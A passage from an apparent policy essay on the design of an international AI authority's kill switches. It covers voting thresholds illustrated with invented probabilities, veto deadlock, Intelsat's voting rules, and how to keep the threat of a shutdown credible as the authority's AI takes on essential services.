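A kill switch that can stop a dangerous authority can also stop a useful one. MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founders access to the kill switches but does not specify how many would have to agree to use them. An example with invented numbers shows why that choice matters a great deal. Suppose each founder has a 5 percent chance per year of wanting to shut the project down for a bad reason, such as a false alarm or a quarrel over money. Suppose also that if the United States tried to take over, each of the other eight would have a 50 percent chance of noticing in time and daring to act.

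| Founders needed to use the switch | Chance of a needless shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping an American takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | More than 99% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 6 | Almost none | 14% |

States with a fighting value of 0.5 needed to be 89 percent sure of a safeguard that would secure them half the stake. In this illustration, only the first two rules meet that standard, and the better of the two would still cause a needless shutdown about every 14 years. If war left states worse off, with a fighting value of 0.2, requiring three founders would be more than enough. Even then, the six-founder rule that MacAskill proposes for decrypting the weights would work poorly for a kill switch.

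The founders' mistakes would probably be correlated, because allies share intelligence and could all believe the same false report. They might also lose their nerve at the same time if they all depended on the United States for their defence.

Vetoes can also stop the authority from acting, even if nobody uses a shutdown switch. The founders would together own 67 percent of MacAskill's project, barely more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If all the equity counted towards the total and no other government had bought any, a founder with as little as half a percent could block such a decision. The authority might then be unable to fix a dangerous model, or to respond when an outsider built one.

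Intelsat's voting rules reduced the risk of deadlock. For some important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5 percent of the votes. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5 percent for certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches. The United States still needed support from allies, but European countries could not block a launch forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. An AI authority could use a similar rule for urgent safety repairs while keeping the stricter rule for anything that made its AI more powerful.

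China might feel safer with its own switch to halt the authority, but it could use the switch while secretly building AI at home. The founders would therefore want to inspect Chinese data centres before allowing this. They could also require one founder to agree before China's switch worked, which would reduce the danger to them but also protect China less. A neutral country's agreement might be required instead, if both sides could find a country they trusted.

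Even a perfectly reliable switch could become too harmful to use. In its early years the authority's AI might do little except research, and turning it off would inconvenience a few thousand scientists. Ten years later the same AI might be running hospitals, ports and power grids in the countries that held the switches. Members could keep the threat of a shutdown believable by maintaining older systems for essential services and by making sure they could shut down the authority's research separately.
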